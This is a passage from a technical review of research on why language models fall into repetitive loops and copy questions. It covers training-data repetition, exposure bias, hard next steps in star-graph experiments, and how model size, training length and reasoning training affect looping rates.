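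Better evidence for their view is that their models repeated themselves less when trained with a different objective, which penalises repeated tokens (see "What reduces degenerate output, and what that shows about its causes"). But when Xu and colleagues pasted repeated sentences into models trained with this objective, the probabilities still rose with almost every copy, so the objective had made loops less common without removing the feedback that causes them.

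### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by how repetitive they were. They split each sorted collection into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

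Repetitive passages may also differ from others in subject and style, so the correlation alone doesn't show that repetition is the cause. Li and colleagues tested this using a method they call repetition dropout. Whenever a sequence of words occurred more than once in a training passage, they hid it from the model's attention with a probability of 0.6, so the model had less help from earlier copies when predicting the text. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the percentage of two-word sequences in the models' greedy output that duplicated an earlier one.

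| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| FreeLaw | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenWebText2 | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 |

Hiding repeated words had a far larger effect than hiding random ones, which is strong evidence that models learn to repeat from repetition in human text. Hiding repeated words also made the models worse at predicting real text, raising perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikitext-103 from 22.0 to 28.3. Hiding random words raised it to 23.5.

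That drawback suggests that the repetition had been useful for training. Li and colleagues sorted 300 repeated word pairs from human text into three groups. About half were grammatical, a quarter related to the passage's topic, and a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from a normally trained GPT-2, only the topic words became noticeably less probable. In the duck problem, the topic words include "Janet" and "eggs". Both a solution and a copy of the question have to use these words, so a model can't simply learn to avoid them.

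The content of later training also matters. Llama 2 7B had a repetition score of 47.8% before any extra training. It scored 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a collection of requests and replies, and 54.1% after training on requests whose replies came from the more repetitive Wikitext-103. A mixture of both collections gave 41.6%. Instruction training therefore doesn't always reduce repetition. However, the two collections differ in more than their repetitiveness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetitive training text.

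### Exposure to the model's own errors

A model trains on text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. An early mistake could lead the model into text unlike anything in its training, where it would make more mistakes.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for such mistakes in GPT-2. They gave it the first 50 tokens of real web passages and used greedy decoding, and 93% of the continuations ended in a loop. They reasoned that if exposure bias causes loops, the text before the loop should contain mistakes large enough to put the model into an unfamiliar internal state.

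To check for mistakes, researchers compared 50 generated continuations, cut off just before the loop began, with the real continuations of the same passages. Without knowing which was which, they identified the generated version 78% of the time (chance is 50%). When the text included the first round of the loop, they were right 92% of the time. A different language model, RoBERTa, also rated the generated text as much less natural soon after the human text ended, and GPT-2's internal states drifted away from those that real text produces.

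Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their two conditions are necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient, because poor text could precede a loop without causing it. Also, 93% of the runs looped, which left few loop-free greedy continuations for comparison.

Other researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in general. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), Tianxing He and colleagues removed the mismatch by letting models continue real text instead of their own. This improved quality only a little, and the improvement did not grow with the length of the text. Xu and colleagues reply that this study chose tokens at random, which lets a model escape from a repeated sentence, so its result may not apply to greedy decoding. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concludes, contrary to He's group, that models trained only on real text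 do accumulate errors when they generate.

### How the explanations fit together

Li and colleagues consider the training objective a superficial explanation, because their models with repetition dropout kept the standard objective and still repeated themselves much less. But Welleck and colleagues kept the standard data, changed the objective, and also reduced repetition. Neither experiment rules out the other cause, because a model learns to copy only if repetition in the training text makes copying useful for prediction and the objective rewards correct predictions.

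Exposure bias is harder to reconcile with the other results. Xu and colleagues inserted the repeated sentences themselves, so self-reinforcement doesn't require an earlier mistake by the model. A model can also copy a question without any clumsy text before it, since the user's question is normal human writing. Exposure bias is therefore a weak explanation of the first copy in word problems. It is a more convincing explanation of later copies, because the input then contains the same question twice. This is rare in training text, so the model has had little practice at continuing from it with a solution.

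Most of the findings fit into one sequence. Human text repeats names and topic words, so training rewards a model for predicting the repetition. Copying circuits such as induction heads make those predictions possible. Greedy decoding picks a copied token whenever it is the most probable next token. The token is then added to the input, which gives the circuits more text to match.

It is unclear whether training data can fully explain self-reinforcement, as Li and colleagues believe. They show sample texts in which a model trained with repetition dropout repeats some phrases but doesn't fall into an endless loop. A stronger check would be to run Xu and colleagues' test on that model by pasting in a sentence 100 times and seeing whether the sentence's probability still climbs.

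### Distraction by the worked example

Another possible cause is the worked example in a few-shot prompt. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, tested whether individual tokens in such an example distract a model while it solves a new problem. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the GSM8K test problems with one worked example at a time, using 45 different examples in total. They then selected 347 problems that the model solved with more than 90% of the examples and studied its failures on them.

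In a sample of 180 failures, repeated output was the largest group, with 65 cases. Another 57 had faulty reasoning, 41 had calculation errors, and 17 mistakenly used information from the worked example. The sample covers only failures on problems that the model nearly always solved, so the 36% share for repeated output can't be assumed to apply to all its errors.

Yan and colleagues suspected that some tokens distract the model by influencing its output directly, without first taking in much information from the words around them. One such token was the "160" in a worked example about jars of coins, a number the model carried over into an unrelated solution. They measured each token's influence by combining its attention weight with the effect of that weight on the model's prediction. The suspect tokens were involved in all ten of the closely examined cases where the model had mistakenly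 used information from a worked example. But they had little effect in 80% of the repetition cases, so the researchers concluded that distraction is an unlikely cause of repetition.

The 80% appears to be about eight out of only ten cases. This result casts doubt on distraction as the usual cause, but ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage.

The loop that Yan and colleagues print contains text from the worked example. The problem asks how many barrels of wine a farm produces from 10 acres, with 5 tons of grapes per acre and 2 barrels per ton. The model correctly answered 100 barrels, then alternated between "205 mph", the answer to the worked example about a car, and "100 barrels" until the reply was cut off. After a few rounds, the loop contained everything an induction head would need to continue it, even without the worked example.

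## Loops that start when the next step is hard

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why it starts. Pipis and colleagues propose that loops often start when the next step of a solution is hard to find and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, is available. The model's preference for the easy step, which they call "risk aversion", results from how training divides up probability.

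### How training favours the easy step

Suppose a small student model learns from solutions written by a larger teacher model. At a certain point in problems like Janet's, the teacher restates a fact 30% of the time and does the right calculation 70% of the time. Restating is easier to learn than choosing the calculation because the words are already in the question. If the student can't tell the right calculation from four others that would be right in other problems, it splits the 70% evenly among all five. Each calculation then gets 14%, so restating, still at 30%, becomes the most likely step.

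Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the general rule. Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text, and each has its own correct step, a₁ to aₙ. In every situation, the text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and the same easy step, a₀, with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart has to use one set of probabilities, q₀ to qₙ, for all of them. Training then minimises the average loss

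ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where the sum runs over the n hard steps and all the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

If the student gives the easy step probability p and splits the rest evenly among n harder steps it confuses, greedy decoding picks the easy step when p is greater than (1 − p) / n, or equivalently when n is greater than (1 − p) / p. For p = 0.3, that threshold is 2.33. If the student confuses two steps, each gets 35%, and greedy decoding still moves on to one of them, though possibly the wrong one. If it confuses three, each gets 23%, which is less than the easy step's 30%, so greedy decoding picks the easy step.

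The student in the example still assigns a total probability of 70% to doing some calculation, but greedy decoding compares the options individually, so this total has no effect. The teacher, which can distinguish the calculations, would always calculate under greedy decoding. A student can therefore loop even after training on text from a teacher that doesn't loop.

The result also depends on how often the easy step appears in the training text. If the teacher restated facts only 2% of the time, the student would have to confuse at least 50 calculations with one another before restating became its top choice. Pipis and colleagues suggest this is one reason many instruction-trained models loop less than reasoning models, whose training text contains much more restating and backtracking.

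The proposition is about whole steps rather than tokens, but Pipis and colleagues argue that it applies directly to language models because the log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Their argument holds for training, but greedy decoding chooses a step one token at a time. If all five calculations began with "So", that word would get 70% of the probability and the model would start one of them. The argument works best when the alternatives begin with different words.

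### The star-graph experiment

Nobody can list the steps that a real model confuses, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle uses a star graph, in which branches lead away from a central point called the root. The main version has five branches, each four steps long. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, a start point that leads only to the root, and a goal at the end of one branch. It then writes a walk from the start to the goal, with one token for each point.

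Only the choice at the root is hard, because everywhere else there is one way forward and the model can look it up in the list. To choose the right branch, the model would have to trace the connections back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised the original puzzle, had shown that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn this and guess instead. Training doesn't find the solution, even though the models are large enough to represent it.

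In the training walks, each move goes forward with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back corresponds to restating a fact. A perfect student using greedy decoding would always go forward. A student that can only guess which of the five branches to take at the root should give each branch 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 and the jump 0.30, so it should move back and forth between the start and the root. It shouldn't get stuck at the start, because both options there are easy to learn and going forward is more probable.

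Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model on two million examples. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of its walks. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it to the end would succeed 20% of the time, so most of the walks must have failed for some reason other than a wrong branch, probably bouncing at the root.

When the branches were two steps long instead of four, a model of the same size was almost always right and did not loop under greedy decoding. The root still had five branches and the training walks still jumped back 30% of the time, so the difference in difficulty explains the difference in looping.

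These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an error involving padding, the filler that brings training sequences to the same length. Both of the paper's mechanisms for starting a loop still appeared after the correction.

A step can also be hard because the model is too small. On a slightly harder version of the puzzle with short branches, the 85-million-parameter model never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A model with 14.2 million parameters returned 10.35 times per walk on average, and one with 7.1 million returned 52.96 times.

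The two smaller models also raised the probability of the easy step, which the proposition doesn't predict. At the root, the jump back should have kept its probability of 0.30, but it averaged 0.47 in the middle-sized model and 0.75 in the smallest. Long loops inflate these averages because they contain many visits to the root. Giving every walk equal weight lowers them to 0.36 and 0.53, still above 0.30. The 85-million-parameter model had the same fault on the long branches early in training, averaging 0.37 after 1% of the steps. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn simple, common actions first. If so, the proposition underestimates how strongly a weak model favours the easy step.

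### Small errors that persist

A model can also loop when none of its options is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk takes one of the five branches at random and follows it to the end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the root and again takes a branch at random. A model that learned these walks perfectly would give each branch a 20% probability on every visit to the root.

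The trained model came close to this. The branch it visited most had a probability of about 21%, but the same branch tended to stay slightly ahead each time the walk returned to the root, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, however small its lead. The model took that branch 11.84 times per walk on average. It reached the goal in 44.43% of walks, close to the 40% it would score by trying two of the five branches and then repeating them.

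Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks to favour untried branches. Once a walk had tried a branch, that branch's probability fell by 10 percentage points, which were divided equally among the untried branches. After one failed attempt, the tried branch had a probability of 10% and the other four had 22.5% each, so an error of one percentage point couldn't make the tried branch the most likely. The model trained on these walks always reached the goal and never took the same branch twice.

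The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch 50% of the time, each of four wrong branches 12.5% of the time, and the other five never. The trained model took the same branch an average of 16.89 times per walk and reached the goal in only 15.0% of walks.

Pipis and colleagues offer a possible explanation. At first, the student can't tell any of the branches apart. Once a walk has followed a wrong branch and come back, that branch is easy to recognise in the text, so the student can learn its correct probability of 12.5%. The student spreads the remaining 87.5% evenly over the nine branches it still can't tell apart, giving each 9.7%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable branch, which is now the one that has just failed.

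### A few looping examples in the training text

As a loop continues, the probability of another round climbs steadily in real models but not in these puzzles. Pipis and colleagues plotted the probability of the top token in two loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B, and in both it rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

They reproduced this rise by making one training walk in 1,000 bounce endlessly between the start and the root. The trained model's probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as it visited the root more times. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

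Such a small share of examples is enough because each repetition is evidence that more will follow, as explained in "Repeating the question". An ordinary training walk goes from the start to the root and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping example always does. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping example by 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the probability is 71% after five rounds and 92% after six.

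The looping examples made existing loops worse but did not start new ones. When Pipis and colleagues added them to the training walks that favoured untried branches, the model still reached the goal every time and never repeated a branch, so there was no repetition for self-reinforcement to strengthen.

### Two loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B

"What counts as degenerate output" describes the two loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B, one on a problem about pairing the letters A to L into words and the other on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22.

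In the letters problem, the model kept restating that each word is a sorted pair instead of finding the insight about the letters H to L. This loop resembles the bouncing at the root because restating was the easy step.

To test that reading, Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had both OpenThinker3 and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. They ran greedy decoding five times on each model, because in practice it doesn't always give identical results. All five of the student's continuations got stuck. None of the teacher's looped, but they came in two versions, one that reached the correct answer and one that missed a case. Both models started from the same text, so the text alone can't have forced the loop.

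In the digits problem, the model correctly found that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. That is possible only if the last digit is 0, which isn't among the available digits. Each time the model started again after this contradiction, it made the same mistake, much as the puzzle model kept returning to the same wrong branch.

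Starting from the first contradiction, the teacher identified the mistake immediately in all five greedy continuations and went on to the correct answer. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times before identifying it. It then started trying the possible last digits one by one and got stuck in another loop.

The original text ended in a similar loop. A new mistake had led the model to look for three digits that add up to 17, instead of the correct 16, when the last digit is 2. It found all three possible sets, 8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4. It only had to count them and try the next value for the last digit, but it kept rechecking 7 + 6 + 4 and the impossible 7 + 5 + 5. When the researchers cut the text inside this loop, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck in it too.

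At each of these three points, they also ran the GPT-5 test from "How evaluations detect it" on both models at two temperatures. Progress meant finding a useful insight at the first point, correcting the mistake at the second, and completing the count at the third. The table shows how many of 50 continuations made progress.

| Where the text was cut | Student, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 1 |
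|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters problem, start of the final loop | 1 | 34 | 8 | 32 |
| Digits problem, first contradiction | 19 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| Digits problem, inside the final loop | 10 | 34 | 27 | 42 |

The first row fits the hard-step explanation well, since the student rarely found a way forward where the teacher usually did. The second row fits the idea of small persistent errors less well because the student's disadvantage is large. Pipis and colleagues consider this loop closer to the ten-branch puzzle, where hardness and persistent errors combine.

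At the third point, the text seems to matter more than the model. The teacher had solved the problem from the earlier point, but it looped when given many more lines of the student's confused and repetitive working. Pipis and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated in the text, or that the teacher has learning errors of its own. Copying could also explain the loop, since the text already contained several copies of the line that the teacher repeated.

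The researchers acknowledge that these three points, from two solutions by one model, don't establish the mechanism. To establish it, they would have to sort the possible continuations into distinct steps and measure the probability of each. This is hard in ordinary language because the same step can be worded in many ways.

### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues studied loops with LoopBench, their set of 700 problems. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations. The others include logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver must track many steps that depend on each other. The researchers distinguish number loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat.

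The two types seem to have different causes. Number loops were about as common in base and instruction-trained models as in reasoning models, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size and family both produced number loops on about 17–18% of the problems, but their rates of statement loops were 2.9% and 24.6%, respectively.

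One number loop began after the model had finished the hard step. Asked for 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places, gpt-oss-20B did the long division one digit at a time and correctly found that the digits repeat after 192 places. But several dozen digits into writing out the result, it began repeating a wrong block of 25 digits. Duan and colleagues attribute number loops to long, naturally periodic output, which fills the recent text with repeating patterns. This resembles the copying described in "Repeating the question" more than a loop caused by a hard next step.

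They trace statement loops to an impasse, in which the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were lying. It found two consistent answers, decided that such a puzzle should have only one, and concluded that it must have made a mistake. It then kept repeating the same search for the mistake. Checking the twelve statements by hand shows that both answers are valid. The model had finished the reasoning and only needed to report both answers, a step that was hard in a different way from choosing a calculation.

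The evidence about model internals in *Circular Reasoning* comes mainly from Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The content of the sentences starts cycling before the wording repeats. During this phase, the model used words such as "But" and "Wait" more often and attended more to earlier uses of them. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 loop-free replies, both measures peaked just before the wording began to repeat.

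A simple classifier based on the models' internal activity could often detect the change early. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it flagged 74% of statement loops before any text repeated, on average 44 sentences ahead. It also flagged 24% of the replies that never looped. The warning signs therefore help predict loops, but many solutions show them and recover.

When a loop starts, the probability of the top token jumps and the uncertainty about the next token falls almost to zero. After several rounds, the model's internal activity at the same words is nearly identical from one round to the next. The model mostly attends to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, so as copies fill the recent text, it has little else nearby to use.

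Duan and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention to words like "But" and "Wait" drives the loop. Their comparison can't establish this, because a model that has run out of useful steps might produce more of these words no matter what starts the repetition. Pipis and colleagues used a better test of cause: they gave one model's text to another, which changes the model but keeps the text the same.

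### From contest problems to school word problems

Some models reach an impasse even on GSM8K problems, which require a few sums rather than the rare insight a contest problem may require. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models on these problems. They split each reply into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as repeated if a language model rated its meaning as almost identical to that of an earlier one. With greedy decoding, repeated paragraphs made up 51.2% of the total for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 23.9% for one with 7 billion and 35.0% for one with 8 billion.

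The 51.2% figure overstates how common loops were. The smallest model's replies averaged 1,904 tokens and the limit was about 32,000, so at most 6% of replies could have reached it. The model also solved 82% of the problems. A few replies that ran to the limit probably supplied most of the repeated paragraphs. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, though, the same model looped in 76% of its replies to AIME problems.

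Once the smallest model began looping on GSM8K, it rarely stopped. Repeats made up about 2% of its paragraphs before the point where Xie and colleagues judged that a loop had started, and 98% after it.

Simple arithmetic can also create the impasse. In another of their examples, a 7-billion-parameter model had to add 6,270 and 3,737 as part of a competition problem. It correctly got 10,007. It then added the second number in parts, as 3,000, 700, 30 and 7, made a mistake and got 9,997. After that, its output kept repeating the question of why the two results differed. The next step was to find the mistake in a sum that a schoolchild could check, so a model could reach the same impasse in a word problem about eggs.

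Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested what happens when a word problem has no next step. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, as if the duck problem left out the price of an egg. The right response is to point out that a number is missing. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 519 tokens on the complete problems and 2,302 on the incomplete ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-trained model from the family the reasoning model was built on, averaged 246 and 219 tokens for the same two sets.

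The longer replies contain rereadings of the question, guesses about what the user might have meant and doubts about those guesses. Fan and colleagues call this a self-doubt loop, but most of these replies were probably not loops in the strict sense, because their average length of 2,302 tokens is far below the usual limits on reply length. In the long replies of one model, s1.1-32B, the average similarity between paragraphs rose only from 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The experiment is stronger evidence that models produce aimless text when they can't solve a problem than that they get stuck in endless loops.

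In every reply to an incomplete problem, s1.1-32B wrote that the problem might have no solution, usually within the first two paragraphs, but only 16% of its replies ended with that conclusion. Like Qwen3-32B with its two valid answers, it kept generating text after it had written the conclusion it needed.

Most of the models in that study have 32 billion parameters or more, but Fan and colleagues induced the same behavior in a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by training it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. Its replies to GSM8K problems became much longer, whether or not a number was missing, and it pointed out missing numbers less often.

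All of this evidence comes from reasoning models, whose training text contains many second attempts. For older models such as GPT-Neo, the hard-step explanation is only a possibility. The duck problem contains four numbers, which form six pairs, so the four arithmetic operations give at least 24 possible first calculations. If a weak model assigned them equal probability, any easy continuation with a probability above 4% would be more likely than any one of them. Copying the question might be such a continuation.

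The same reasoning explains why weak models usually make ordinary mistakes instead of repeating the question. Worked solutions seldom restate the question several times, so a model trained on them may give copying it a probability below 4%. Greedy decoding would then pick one of the 24 calculations, probably a wrong one. This fits what Długosz and colleagues found, that the vast majority of errors were wrong numbers.

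None of these studies measured the probability of copying at the point where a plain model began to copy a question. A simple experiment would be to give GPT-Neo problems of equal length, some that take one step to solve and others that take several. If hard steps start the copying, GPT-Neo should copy the multi-step problems more often.

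## Whether small size, short training or hard problems are to blame

Experiments link degenerate output, such as a copied question or an endless loop, to small model size, short training and hard problems. But the kind of text a model trained on can matter more than its size. In tests by Duan and colleagues, an instruction-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got stuck repeating sentences on 0.8% of problems, while a reasoning model of the same size and family did so on 44.9%.

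### Size within a family

The best way to test the effect of size is to compare models trained on the same text. The table shows the percentage of replies that looped when Pipis and colleagues gave AIME problems to two groups of reasoning models, using greedy decoding.

| Models | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 49 | 37 |
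| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B in the last column | 30 | 10 | 4 |

Smaller models looped more in both rows. The drop from 10% to 4% is weaker evidence about size than the other drops, because QwQ-32B is the teacher rather than a larger OpenThinker3 model. Smaller models and student models also looped more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, so the pattern isn't specific to mathematics.

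Size is a poor guide to how often models loop when they come from different families. OpenThinker3-7B looped about a quarter as often as the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Under the stricter rule of 60 repetitions, the larger model still looped more than twice as often.

### Why LoopBench shows no trend

Duan and colleagues found "no significant correlation" between repetition and either model size or distillation on LoopBench, their set of long calculations and logic puzzles. They concluded that loops come from how models generate text, not from limited capacity. Their published rates suggest a different reading if number loops and statement loops are counted separately. The table gives the percentage of LoopBench problems on which two families of reasoning models looped at a temperature of 0.6.

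| Model | Statement loops | Number loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 44.9 | 17.1 | 62.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 37.1 | 19.1 | 56.3 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 18.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.4 | 22.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3 | 26.4 | 30.7 |

The total for Qwen3 barely changes with size because larger models had fewer statement loops but more number loops. The smallest model in each family also had the most statement loops at the other two temperatures, 0.1 and 1.0. Larger Qwen3 models may have more number loops because they keep going for longer in calculations that require hundreds of digits, which gives them more chances to start repeating digits.

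AIME problems rarely call for long strings of digits, so the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted were probably mostly repeated sentences. The two studies' findings about size are consistent for that kind of loop.

The LoopBench and AIME tests also covered different model sizes. The smallest model in the LoopBench tests had 7 billion parameters, but the largest drops on AIME came between 1.5 and 7 billion. The LoopBench results therefore provide little evidence about the models that most often produce degenerate output.

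The decoding settings differed too. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding without a repetition penalty, whereas Duan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and applied a mild penalty. Both groups gave AIME problems to the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. It looped in 49% of replies in the first study, but in the second it looped in 17% at a temperature of 0.1 and 7% at 0.6. The second study's AIME rates are all multiples of 1/30, so they probably come from one reply to each of 30 problems. The 7% would then be two replies, too few to show a trend.

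Duan and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't cause loops, citing DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model that looped on only 15% of LoopBench problems. This result shows that a distilled model can be fairly stable, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim by Pipis and colleagues that distilled models loop more than their own teachers. Refuting that would require comparing the model with its teacher.

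Comparing models of similar size gives better evidence that size isn't decisive. Four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters looped on 15%, 29%, 41% and 62% of LoopBench problems. That spread is far wider than the gap between the smallest and largest distilled Qwen models, and it must come mainly from differences in what the models learned.

### Length of training

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models lists that were impossible to complete, to separate the effects of size, training length and instruction training. One prompt began a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. A model that has named all five can stop, change the subject, repeat itself or invent more colours. The researchers wrote 95 such prompts, used greedy decoding, and labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

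One model was asked to list 25 planets in the solar system. It named the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the other 12 places by repeating names from the second group. After running out of answers, it began repeating the question. It wrote out the opening line of the prompt again, started a new list with Mercury, and continued in this way indefinitely.

The best comparison for size is Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The small models mostly repeated items, while the larger ones gave more correct items but also invented more. Part of this shift is unavoidable, because a 25-item list with fewer repetitions must contain more of something else. But the shift also appeared when the prompt didn't specify a number of items. Between the smaller and larger models, the average number of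 repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the number of invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

The developers of Pythia also saved copies of each model throughout its training, so Ivgi and colleagues could vary the amount of training a model had without changing its size. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model mainly repeated items. With further training, it repeated less and both recalled and invented more. The researchers saw the same trend in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and in two OLMo models.

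This is good evidence that very short training causes repetition, but it doesn't explain GPT-Neo's copies of the duck problem. GPT-Neo had trained on 420 billion tokens, at least a hundred times as many as the Pythia model that mainly repeated itself. It could still have had too little training on worked solutions, which the total token count doesn't measure.

Instruction training had a similar effect to more parameters or more training, generally making models repeat fewer items and invent more. The difference from the base versions was large for OLMo and Llama 2 and smaller for the Dolly models, which are Pythia models with lighter instruction training.

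Models tended to follow the same order within single replies, starting with correct items, moving on to invented ones and ending with repetition. Ivgi and colleagues used statistical tests to rule out chance for every model and data set they checked. They also asked models for biographies and measured the share of distinct tokens in each text. This share was usually between 0.7 and 0.8 in human-written biographies, but fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in those from weaker models. It also fell for Llama 3 8B, but more slowly, so a stronger model can also end in repetition if it writes for long enough.

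These tests measured recall of facts, and the researchers avoided tasks that need complex reasoning. In a word problem, the closest equivalent of an invented planet is a wrong calculation or a made-up quantity. If the same order holds for word problems, an improving model should stop copying questions before it learns to solve them, and its failures should become ordinary wrong answers. GPT-Neo changed this way after extra training on GSM8K. Degenerate output may therefore drop with little or no gain in accuracy.

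One result also shows that automatic scoring can hide a copied prompt. Ivgi and colleagues added three sample lists to the prompt. Each list stopped when the correct items ran out, and a new list followed. By the automatic count, Pythia-410M learned very well to change the topic in the same way. But when the researchers read its replies, they found that it typically wrote a few items and then repeated its list endlessly, along with the prompt in one of the two tests.

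### Too few long examples

Small models can also get worse when developers train them on too few examples of long reasoning. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) took nine instruction-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained each on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They averaged each model's accuracy over three collections of competition problems.

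After training on 8,000 examples, accuracy fell and replies became much longer in every family. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%, but rose well above 50% after 16,000 examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to recover. The smallest models never recovered, even with 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B at 15%, down from 24%.

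To see whether the longer replies were useful, Luo and colleagues tested the models on plain arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. Training on 8,000 examples lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 30% and raised the average length of its replies from about 600 tokens to 3,600, which is more than 15 operations need. In the replies the researchers examined, a model trained on 8,000 examples repeatedly wrote "wait" and restated equations but kept making similar mistakes, while a model trained on 64,000 examples checked its steps more effectively.

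The models seem to learn the habit of checking before they learn to find mistakes. In the Qwen models, the share of replies in which the model reconsidered earlier work rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 examples. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these replies were about 2,000 tokens longer than their other replies. This fits the argument in "Loops that start when the next step is hard", since it is easier to learn to write "wait" than to find a specific error.

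The number of examples may not be the only cause. Luo and colleagues used larger batches for larger training sets, so every model received between 3,000 and 4,000 parameter updates. For the models trained on 8,000 examples, each update averaged over only eight examples, compared with 64 or more for the three largest sets. Averaging over fewer examples makes updates noisier, which could have caused some of the damage.

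Luo and colleagues found that too few examples make a small model's working longer and more repetitive, but they don't report how often the model gets permanently stuck in a loop. They generated replies at a temperature of 0.6 because greedy decoding produces a lot of repetition in models that write long replies.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports a similar effect of size. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored over 10 points lower on two collections of competition problems when trained on long solutions than when trained on short ones. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 15 points higher with the long ones.

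One explanation is that small models make more mistakes per step. *D-COT* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets 98% of its steps right, it has an 82% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but a 13% chance of completing a hundred. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself. Mistakes per step also explain wrong answers better than they explain loops, although more mistakes lead to more contradictions, and a contradiction can start a loop.

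### Instruction-trained and reasoning models

Models of equal size provide the clearest evidence that the kind of training matters. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had statement loops on 0.8%, 0% and 0.6% of LoopBench problems. For the distilled Qwen models of the same sizes, the rates in the table above are 44.9%, 37.1% and 36.0%. Reasoning training is therefore associated with a rate more than 35 percentage points higher at every size, while increasing the distilled models' size from 7 to 32 billion parameters lowers their rate by only about nine points.

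In the AIME tests by Pipis and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, although it was among the smallest models tested. Its low token limit could have hidden some loops in which the repeated passage was long, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a small model must loop. The larger Phi-4 also barely looped, unlike the reasoning models built on it. However, instruction training did not always prevent looping, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both looped, though less than the corresponding reasoning models.

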